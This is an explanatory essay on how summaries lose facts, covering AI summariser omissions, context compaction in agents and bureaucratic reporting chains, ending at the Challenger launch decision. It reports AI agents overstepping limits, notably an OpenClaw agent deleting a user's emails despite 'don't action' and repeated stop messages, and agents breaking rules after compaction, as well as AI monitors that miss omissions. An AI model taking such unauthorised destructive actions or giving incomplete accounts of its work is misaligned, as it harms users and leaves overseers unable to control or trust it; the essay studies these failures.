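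The main difficulty was that some rules take several lives to discover. One life might show that a lamp was dim when an operation failed, and another that it was bright when the operation succeeded. Like the two connector types in the earlier example, these observations are useful only together. A writer who has seen only one has no reason to include it in the note, so the next writer can't compare it with what they see. The loss was 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives with its own memory, and averaged 1.01 marks in the 23 that took it more than four lives or that it never solved.

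An investigator who follows a slow pattern of misuse through successive summaries could have the same problem. But these worlds were artificial and used very short notes, so the percentages may not carry over to real logs. The study also leaves open what happens to facts that a writer already understands but considers unimportant, and that judgment is the more likely reason for a summary to omit a deletion.

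### Retelling by people and models

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such chains in his serial reproduction experiments of 1932, in which one person retold a story, the next retold that version, and so on. The stories became simpler and their meaning shifted. Later theory predicts that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expected. Unusual events would then be especially likely to be lost or distorted.

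*Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models, using more than 200 paragraphs from news, medicine, law and other fields. Five people in turn summarised a paragraph in 50 to 60 words, and everyone after the first saw only the previous summary. Several language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did the same.

The text changed most in the human chains. The average drift per step, based on the similarity between neighbouring texts, was 0.24 for people and between 0.11 and 0.21 for the models. A separate program estimated how far the summaries followed logically from the original paragraph. Human summaries scored 0.46 and model summaries scored 0.66 to 0.82. The paper concludes that chains made up only of models drifted most, which contradicts its own results.

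Acharjee and colleagues also report that mixed chains of people and models did better on the logical test than most unmixed chains, but the mixed chains had only two steps and so had fewer chances to introduce errors. The test is also a poor measure of omission. "The agent tidied the project folder" follows logically from a log in which the agent also deleted the backups, so leaving out the deletion would not lower the score.

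Chains of people sometimes do well. Yibo Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. These chains learned about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. In the chains of models, each successor faced a new layout, so the two results are hard to compare.

### Losses inside an agent's software

A single agent can contain several stages, even if it never writes a summary. Sehgal and colleagues studied the agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems and describe five points where its software can lose information. These occur when the software delivers a tool's result to the model, limits the number of steps the model can take to act on it, keeps only part of the conversation, passes findings to the stage that writes the verdict, and, in some cases, stores them for the next run.

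The agent divided its work among subtasks called workers. In one set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly their step limit, and 98 passed nothing on to the final stage. That stage could not distinguish a worker that had searched and found nothing from one that had found something and failed to report it.

Losses like these are highly correlated. When the harness shortened long tool results, it usually removed the same fields each time, so calling the tool again seldom recovered them. In line with this, the agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in a list near the start of the result, but 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in a list near the end.

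To test whether the cuts caused this, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the software and then put the faults back one at a time. With the repaired software, the agent found the culprit in 14 of 15 runs, using a median of 53 tool calls. With the cuts restored, it found the culprit in all 15 runs, but the median rose to 68 calls. They then reversed the order of the fields so that the cuts removed the list that named the culprit. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent was again right in all 15 runs, with a median of 76 calls. The culprit was the busiest process in the system, so the agent could still find it at the top of other tables.

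The agent may have no other way to find a less conspicuous culprit. In a trace from a real system with 21 containers, the cut removed all 128 entries from the list that contained the culprit. The agent named the culprit in none of the five runs with the cut and in three of the six runs without it. These are too few runs to rule out chance, and it is still unknown how much of the original accuracy gap the cuts explain.

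### Reports that climb a hierarchy

Government offices are also staged pipelines, because each level of officials condenses the reports of the level below. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials inevitably distort the information they pass upwards and that these distortions often accumulate at each level. The people at the top may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. The paper is a short preview of the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) and gives no measured rates of loss. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites the book for the claim that information condensed by many officials, one after another, differs greatly in quality from the original.

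The coin relay leaves out officials' motives. In the relay, a listener who mishears is equally likely to turn heads into tails or tails into heads, so a second mistake sometimes corrects the first. If officials only turn bad news into good news, no later change restores the bad news.

The loss also depends on what the levels pass on. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control based on measured results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control based on supervising people's behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study is about management styles, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss of facts in reports.

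Downs concluded that leaders need redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though both look inefficient. The coin relay suggests that a bypass helps more than a redundant channel. One chain of five listeners provides 0.08 bits of information about the coin, two separate chains together provide 0.15, and a single call directly from the room where the coin landed provides 0.53.

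## What do AI summarisers leave out of documents?

In studies of scientific abstracts, care records, clinical notes and videos, AI summarisers left out some kinds of fact far more often than others. Many of the omitted facts could affect a decision.

### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

In the example with 10,000 agent sessions, the summaries mention 70 of the 100 unauthorised deletions. Suppose the company has the same model summarise every log a second time. If each deletion had a 70% chance of being mentioned each time, the second set of summaries would mention about 21 of the missing 30, bringing the total to about 91. But if the model always leaves out a certain kind of deletion, such as old backups removed during a tidy-up, the second set will omit the same 30.

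A reviewer who knows the pattern can use it. Suppose the retention rate is still 70% but, unlike in the original example, all 30 omitted deletions happened in database jobs, and the summaries show which 1,000 sessions were database jobs. The reviewer could open those 1,000 logs and find all 30. If they opened 1,000 unremarkable sessions at random instead, they would find about three.

### When the summary has room to spare

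The most obvious cause of omission is lack of space. A 200-word summary of a 20,000-word file has to leave out nearly everything, including facts almost as important as the ones it keeps. But models also omit central facts when they have plenty of space.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise two 25-second animated videos of a road accident. In both videos, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and then gets up, but the road sign at the junction differs. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the prompt asked for a factual account of at least 300 words that included everything important. Each model summarised each video five times.

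The researchers listed 19 central details, and the summaries left out 51.6% of them on average. ChatGPT and Gemini omitted almost the same share, 52.1% and 51.1%. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. The summaries averaged about 305 words, which is enough room for a sentence about it. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that some summaries stated that there was no pedestrian.

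The two clips were nearly identical, so these figures are a poor guide to videos in general. The models may also have missed the collision before they started writing. It lasts only a moment, and a model that receives only some of a video's frames might not get any that show it. A longer summary would not help in that case, because the collision would have been lost to an unintended filter, like the one that cut off long tool results in the Linux agent.

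Position can matter in text too. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, models made least use of evidence in the middle of long inputs. A summariser with the same weakness would be more likely to miss a deletion recorded halfway through a log than one recorded in the last few lines, regardless of which was more serious.

### Guessing what is important

A summariser that does not know what the reader has to decide must guess which facts matter. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two successive versions of a frontier model grade the importance of the same 171 details from medical consultations. The versions agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Models given written grading rules reached a kappa of 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models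 and more details. Without such rules, upgrading a summariser may change which facts it leaves out.

Fox and colleagues studied AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. They cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, but these figures do not show how many notes contained errors. A companion study ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication, which can directly affect treatment.

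Clinicians leave things out as well. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians, taken from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and in one collection 56% of the differences were missing facts. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate, since a good short note does not have to repeat everything the patient said. The comparison still suggests that a clinician's note is a poor standard for judging whether an AI note is complete.

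Which details a model treats as important can also depend on something irrelevant. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers for a London local authority, and made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed. Four models summarised both versions under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

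Google's Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times in the summaries about men and 14,391 times in those about women, a difference of 4.7%. For mental health, the difference was 8.1%. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures.

Differences between individual Gemma summaries could be large, even though the averages look small. One man's summary recorded that he had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary for the otherwise identical woman mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary described a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's referred to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". A manager allocating care from these summaries could easily conclude that the men needed more help.

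The differences came mainly from omissions in the summaries about women, not from illnesses that Gemma added to the summaries about men. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a term appeared in a summary but not in the matching original.

A higher length limit might not have removed the bias. Rickman also measured how positive or negative the summaries sounded, and the difference between men's and women's summaries did not depend significantly on the limit.

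A later review, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, takes the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 as a sign that the bias came from how one model was trained, not from the technology itself. But Llama 3 is not necessarily a safe choice for other tasks. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries from Wikipedia. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the descriptions were at most 500 words long, so newer models and full care records could give different results.

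### From careful findings to general statements

Models also tend to replace precise statements with more general ones. One medical abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients. The model left out the doses, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. The same sentence could summarise a five-year trial, so a reader cannot tell from it how strong the evidence was.

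Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, took this example from a set of 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of these things:

- described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective"
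- stated a result in the present tense
- recommended an action.

Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
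|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy thus made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the models may resemble people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to. The prompt's wording may also explain why it didn't help, though not why it made the summaries worse. It prohibited inaccuracies, and a summary that omits "through 26 weeks" may contain no sentence that looks inaccurate.

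The need to shorten a text does not explain the broad conclusions either. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Training may be one cause, since people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident statements that apply widely, which the model then learns to produce.

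These figures probably overstate the number of harmful omissions. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broader, even if it kept every number. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Losing a dose or the length of a trial is more serious than a change of tense, because a doctor may need that detail to decide on a treatment. An agent that summarises its own instructions can lose a restriction such as "delete nothing except temporary files" in the same way.

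Summaries can also lose criticism. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a study of chatbot summaries of product reviews. More than a quarter of the summaries changed the tone of the review, for example from mixed to positive, according to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*. The researchers then had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, so they were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

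### Has the problem shrunk?

In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, newer models often did worse than older ones. With the simple prompt, Llama 2 wrote broad conclusions for 51% of the medical abstracts and Llama 3.3 for 89%. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 40%, compared with 19% for Claude 2 and 20% for the abstracts themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall result only narrowly missed statistical significance.

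Later tests still show omissions. *The summary that ate the caveat* cites an informal field test from March 2026 in which Ross had ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise a single historical text. The summaries dropped "almost all narrative substance", including the only woman who took an active part in the events.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) covers a related problem in AI assistants that store information about their users. When the assistants had user preferences in memory, such as a preference for short answers, they left out decision-critical facts without telling the user. The rate ranged from 7% to 49% across five models.

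None of these studies repeats an earlier test on the same texts with newer models, so they cannot show whether omission has become more or less common. Together with the results on accident videos and clinical notes, they show that omission was still common in 2026.

### Why missing facts are hard to notice

Readers can sometimes spot an invented claim without opening the record, but a note that leaves out an allergy gives them no sign that it is missing. Two of the three commercial scribes in the companion study recorded invented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, a mistake that anyone who knows the appointment took place by telephone can see.

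Someone has to read the source and compare it with the summary to find an omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In the agent-session example, a reviewer can check the 70 mentioned deletions by searching 70 logs for a particular event, but would have to go through 9,930 logs to be sure of finding the other 30.

Models can struggle to identify omissions even when they are given both the original and the shortened version. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect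 score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40 on code. Fu and colleagues then tested three of the models on texts with lines added instead of removed. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

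The models had the complete original, so the data processing inequality does not explain these failures. In the terms used earlier, the missing lines were buried rather than absent. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight different parts of its input. A removed line leaves nothing in the copy to weight. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the placeholder also made the task easier by showing where to look.

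The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for oversight, because a single missing line may be the important one.

An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line in these tests, but it would not work on a summary, which rewords nearly everything. Companies therefore often use a second AI model to check for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested such AI judges on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how they were set up. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

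Rewording the judges' instructions or having them vote did not produce a useful detector. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because this turns a search for something missing into a series of ordinary checks. One version of this method wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes and caught only 36.9% of those with omissions.

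*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Small models found only 10% to 15% of the missing answers, although they readily added unnecessary ones to lists that were already complete. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, added answers more often but was no better at identifying the missing ones.

People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a human reviewer who saw the original events before reading the summary can have a different problem.

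In the second part of the accident study, 328 people watched one of the videos and read a ChatGPT summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. Some of them read a version in which the researchers had changed the road sign. Techno-Science reports that 83.6% of those who read the correct version remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the altered one. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference.

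This experiment shows that a witness's memory of an event is less reliable side information than it seems. A police officer who checks a report from memory may already remember the event as the report describes it. However, the researchers planted a false detail, so the experiment does not show that omissions change people's memories.

### Does it help to name the decision?

Developers can tell the summariser what the reader has to decide, which gives it a basis for selecting what is important. Several results support this. Written rules made models agree much more about which medical details mattered. In Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipelines, asking for "every relationship" between the quantities prevented much of the loss. *Remembered as Brief* reports that much of the missing content came back when the assistant determined which points it had to mention before adapting the answer to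 the user's preferences.

However, a summariser can give an incomplete answer even when it has an exact question. The small summarisers that He and colleagues tested had the question in advance, and most of their errors were still omissions.

Prompts often name a general purpose instead of a question. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) prompted Gemini for two or three sentences on the legally relevant elements of a video, for use in "a legal form or insurance claim". An insurer may have to decide who was at fault, how much damage there was and whether the policy covers it, and each decision may depend on different facts. The prompt limited the summary to facts from the video, which guards against invention, but did not require every fact that could affect the claim.

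Suppose the company with the 10,000 sessions adds one sentence to its summariser's prompt, telling it to report every deletion and whether the user had asked for it. If the number of unauthorised deletions mentioned then rises from 70 to 95, the chance that an unremarkable summary omits one falls from 0.30% to 0.05%.

A month later, the company learns that some agents may have copied customer data to an outside server. The prompt contained no instruction to report copying, and the new details about deletions may have taken up space that the summariser would otherwise have used to mention it. If the company has kept the logs, it can summarise them again with a prompt about copied data, but it had no reason to do this until someone thought to ask about copying.

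## What happens when an AI agent summarises its own instructions?

An AI agent that works for long enough has to summarise its own history, and the summary can leave out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything".

### How context compaction works

When an agent's context approaches the model's limit, the software around the model carries out context compaction in three steps.

Before compacting, the software checks whether the context has reached a set share of its token limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and a share of 80%, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that this threshold varies widely. Claude Code waits until the context is 13,000 tokens short of its effective limit, while Hermes compacts when its context is roughly half full.

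Next, the software prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of the prompts in use. Anthropic's is a request for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and the next steps. The other comes from Pi, a program that the personal assistant OpenClaw builds on, and sets the summary's headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

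Finally, the summary replaces the history. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens. Some agents then restore part of the original content, such as up to five files in Claude Code and earlier user messages in Mistral Vibe. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that at the next compaction, the agent summarises a context that already contains the previous summary.

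*TraceLab* (2026) found that 9.7% of coding-agent sessions had at least one compaction, and that those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Sessions with compactions tend to be long. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which the sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens.

After compaction, the agent relies on a summary of its earlier work, as a later reviewer in a pipeline does. The model does not learn from the session, so it can recover an instruction missing from the summary only from another source, such as a file on disk.

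### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the chat, in which she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

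Yue wrote that the same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she explained. This is her own account, and the screenshot does not include the summary that would show what was left out. Losing the original instruction would also not explain why the agent kept going after receiving three new messages to stop.

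### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to review 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens using the Pi prompt. The researchers ran the task to that point 20 times, then continued each run from its summary five times, using a different neutral message each time, such as "Keep going."

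The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, even though the prompt had a heading for constraints. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%). This comparison is based on only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule.

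When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore explains many, but not all, of the deletions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the cause more directly. Agents received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then worked on other things before receiving a request that would break it. Across seven models, agents never broke the rule with the full history in view, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The agent broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back.

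The choice of summariser affected rule-breaking more than the choice of agent. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them. As an agent, GLM-5.1 went from 7% with its own summaries to 53% with DeepSeek's, so an agent's apparent reliability may come from its summariser.

Compaction had much less effect on compliance with rules that models follow anyway. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models also learn the general rules in training, whereas they can get a spending limit, or Yue's request to wait, only from their context.

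### How many rules survive

In their main test, Wang and colleagues added one of 15 rules to the first user message of a long history, had a summariser compact it, and checked whether the summary still contained the rule. One rule was to draft emails but never send them. On average, 17% of the rules survived. This figure includes two simple methods that do not write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average would be about 23%.

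The table gives the share of rules that survived with some of the summarisers. The histories were 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Summariser and prompt | Agent tasks | Web research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
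| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The same model with the same prompt kept nearly every rule in one setting and almost none in another. The chats may be unusually hard, because the researchers made each one by joining well over a hundred separate conversations. A summariser could easily assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied by the last.

On agent tasks, rule retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The summaries grew much less than the histories. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for the 10,000-token histories and 631 for those ten times as long, so it had to cover far more material in about the same space.

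Retention also depended on where a rule appeared. On agent tasks, the same summariser kept 36% of the rules from the first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. People often state their rules at the start, where the fewest were kept. Calling a rule an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% when the rule did not say how long it applied.

Keeping the full history does not fully solve the problem either, because a rule can be buried in it. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b questions with two possible actions, one of which broke the rule. The model chose the permitted action in only 59% to 71% of cases when its context contained the whole history, including the rule, but in at least 93% when the context contained a summary followed by the rule.

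### Storing the rules separately

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep every lasting rule. In the chats, this raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, so both models still left out most of the rules.

Tirmazi and colleagues also found that a summariser can fail even when it is told what the summary is for. They gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was in the set. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure for checking set membership, made far fewer errors. Retaining 15,000 items is much harder than retaining one rule, but the result suggests that some information needs to be stored as something other than a written summary.

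Wang and colleagues therefore stored the rules separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule to a list. After each compaction, the software adds the list to the end of the summary. The list held 90.3% of the rules from the chats, 93.7% from the agent tasks and 95.1% from the web research. With the list, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of cases, compared with about 54% without it.

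This works because the rules no longer pass through the summary and the small model has to answer one specific question about one short message. It does not read tool results or files, so it would miss a rule in a policy document the agent opened. It was also least reliable for rules about what the agent may do, such as waiting for approval, catching 88% of them.

Chen tested a similar method, in which the software restores the exact wording of the rules after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. In the inbox test, 13 in 100 sessions still had violations, perhaps because the email agent received repeated messages to keep going, while Chen's agents faced a single request.

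Keeping some of the original text unsummarised can also help. Of the four compaction methods that Chen compared, only the one that kept the oldest messages word for word led to no violations. Rules in the system prompt, the instructions that many agents exempt from compaction, were also safe. That is of limited use to someone who gives a new rule mid-session.

### Why task scores can hide the loss

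Developers could easily miss this problem if they only check whether their agents finish the task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lower setting and twice at the higher, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse with frequent compaction, scoring 38% instead of about 60% on reproducing research papers.

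An agent rebuilding a program was given three rules against cheating: it could not copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything other than its own work. The agent's first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules, even though it had been explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. By the tenth compaction, or round of summarising, an average of 1.93 were missing, because each summary was based on the one before. Across all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

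Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requests for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Overall, 81% of these instructions survived, compared with 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The sessions used different models and software from those tests, and the instructions also differed. Many of the real instructions were feature requests, which are part of the task itself, while Wang and colleagues mostly inserted rules that had little to do with the surrounding conversation. In 126 cases where the rule came from a real software project, their summarisers still kept at most 28.6%, so the type of rule cannot explain the whole difference.

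Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files that remain on disk. An agent that forgets how far it got can open the half-finished program and check. But the files don't show which of them the user wanted left alone, or that the internet is off limits. The agents could therefore finish their work after losing so much context. The files don't by themselves explain why the summaries dropped prohibitions more often than feature requests, since the researchers judged the text of each summary without regard to the files. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition.

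Other agents depend more on their history. Satish and colleagues found that summarising the history of an agent running the small model Qwen3.5-35B reduced the share of software problems it solved from 53% to 42%. Replacing old tool results with a placeholder caused no such drop. The software always kept the original task word for word, so the agent must have lost something else it needed, such as what it had learned from earlier steps. Compaction also started much earlier in these tests, at about 15,000 tokens.

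A dropped rule does not always lead to a violation. An agent that has lost a rule against using the internet, for example, may never need the internet. In the program-building task, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the compactions that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that cheated had done so before the first compaction. Chen found much higher violation rates because every test ended with a request to do what the rule prohibited.

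### Access to the full history

In one method that Salle and colleagues tested, the software saved the complete history to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. This should, in principle, have lost nothing, but it did not improve scores on any of the three sets of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 38% to about 24%.

Access to the full history was therefore not enough to raise scores. The reason is unclear because Salle and colleagues do not report how often the agents opened the file. The agents may have ignored it, or they may have read it and found little that was not already in their other files. The researchers also did not test whether the file helped agents follow the rules, which is where it could have helped most.

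*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models retrieve archived material. The software lets the model decide when to compact and which part of its history to replace, and archives the originals so that the model can retrieve them. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after at least 19% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after at least 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after at least 3%. The minimum for Claude Opus 5.5 was 14%, but it compacted so rarely that this is only a rough estimate.

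With a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of questions about US government finances correctly when it managed its own context, compared with 21% under automatic compaction. Some of this gain may come from better decisions about what to compact and when, so the difference does not measure the value of the archive alone.

Questions about finances also give an agent a reason to look back, because an agent that needs a figure for 1987 will notice if the summary lacks it. It has no similar way to notice a missing rule. Suppose that in one of the 10,000 sessions the user wrote "keep the backups", and compaction then removed that message from the agent's context. The agent could find it by searching the saved history for "backups" before deleting them. But if the summary describes the task as tidying the project folder, the agent has no reason to search.

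## Which real decisions turned on something a summary left out?

Like an agent that has lost the message about the backups, officials who decide from briefings can have no reason to look for a missing fact, because they don't know it exists. Public inquiries have reconstructed a few such decisions almost hour by hour. To judge whether an omission changed a decision, we need to know what the source record contained, what the summary left out, whether the decision maker could have learned the missing fact another way, and whether they would probably have decided differently with it. The last answer is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun the decision.

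Bad decisions made from summaries can result from distortion or disregard as well as omission. In distortion, the summary misstates a fact. In disregard, the summary states the fact correctly but the decision maker sets it aside, and a more complete summary does little to prevent that.

### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found later that year that the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that the booster manufacturer's engineers had opposed launching in the cold.

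NASA's launch approval was a pipeline with four levels. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, certified their own parts. Project managers, including those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reviewed these certificates and reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, oversaw the final review at headquarters.

The lower levels had documented the O-ring problem. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage to a seal in 1985, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to hold up further flights until everyone agrees the problem is under control. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The commission found no mention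 of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper that the readiness reviews for Challenger's flight produced.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers went through 14 charts with Marshall officials by telephone and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The Marshall officials challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour, overruled their engineers, and came back to recommend launching.

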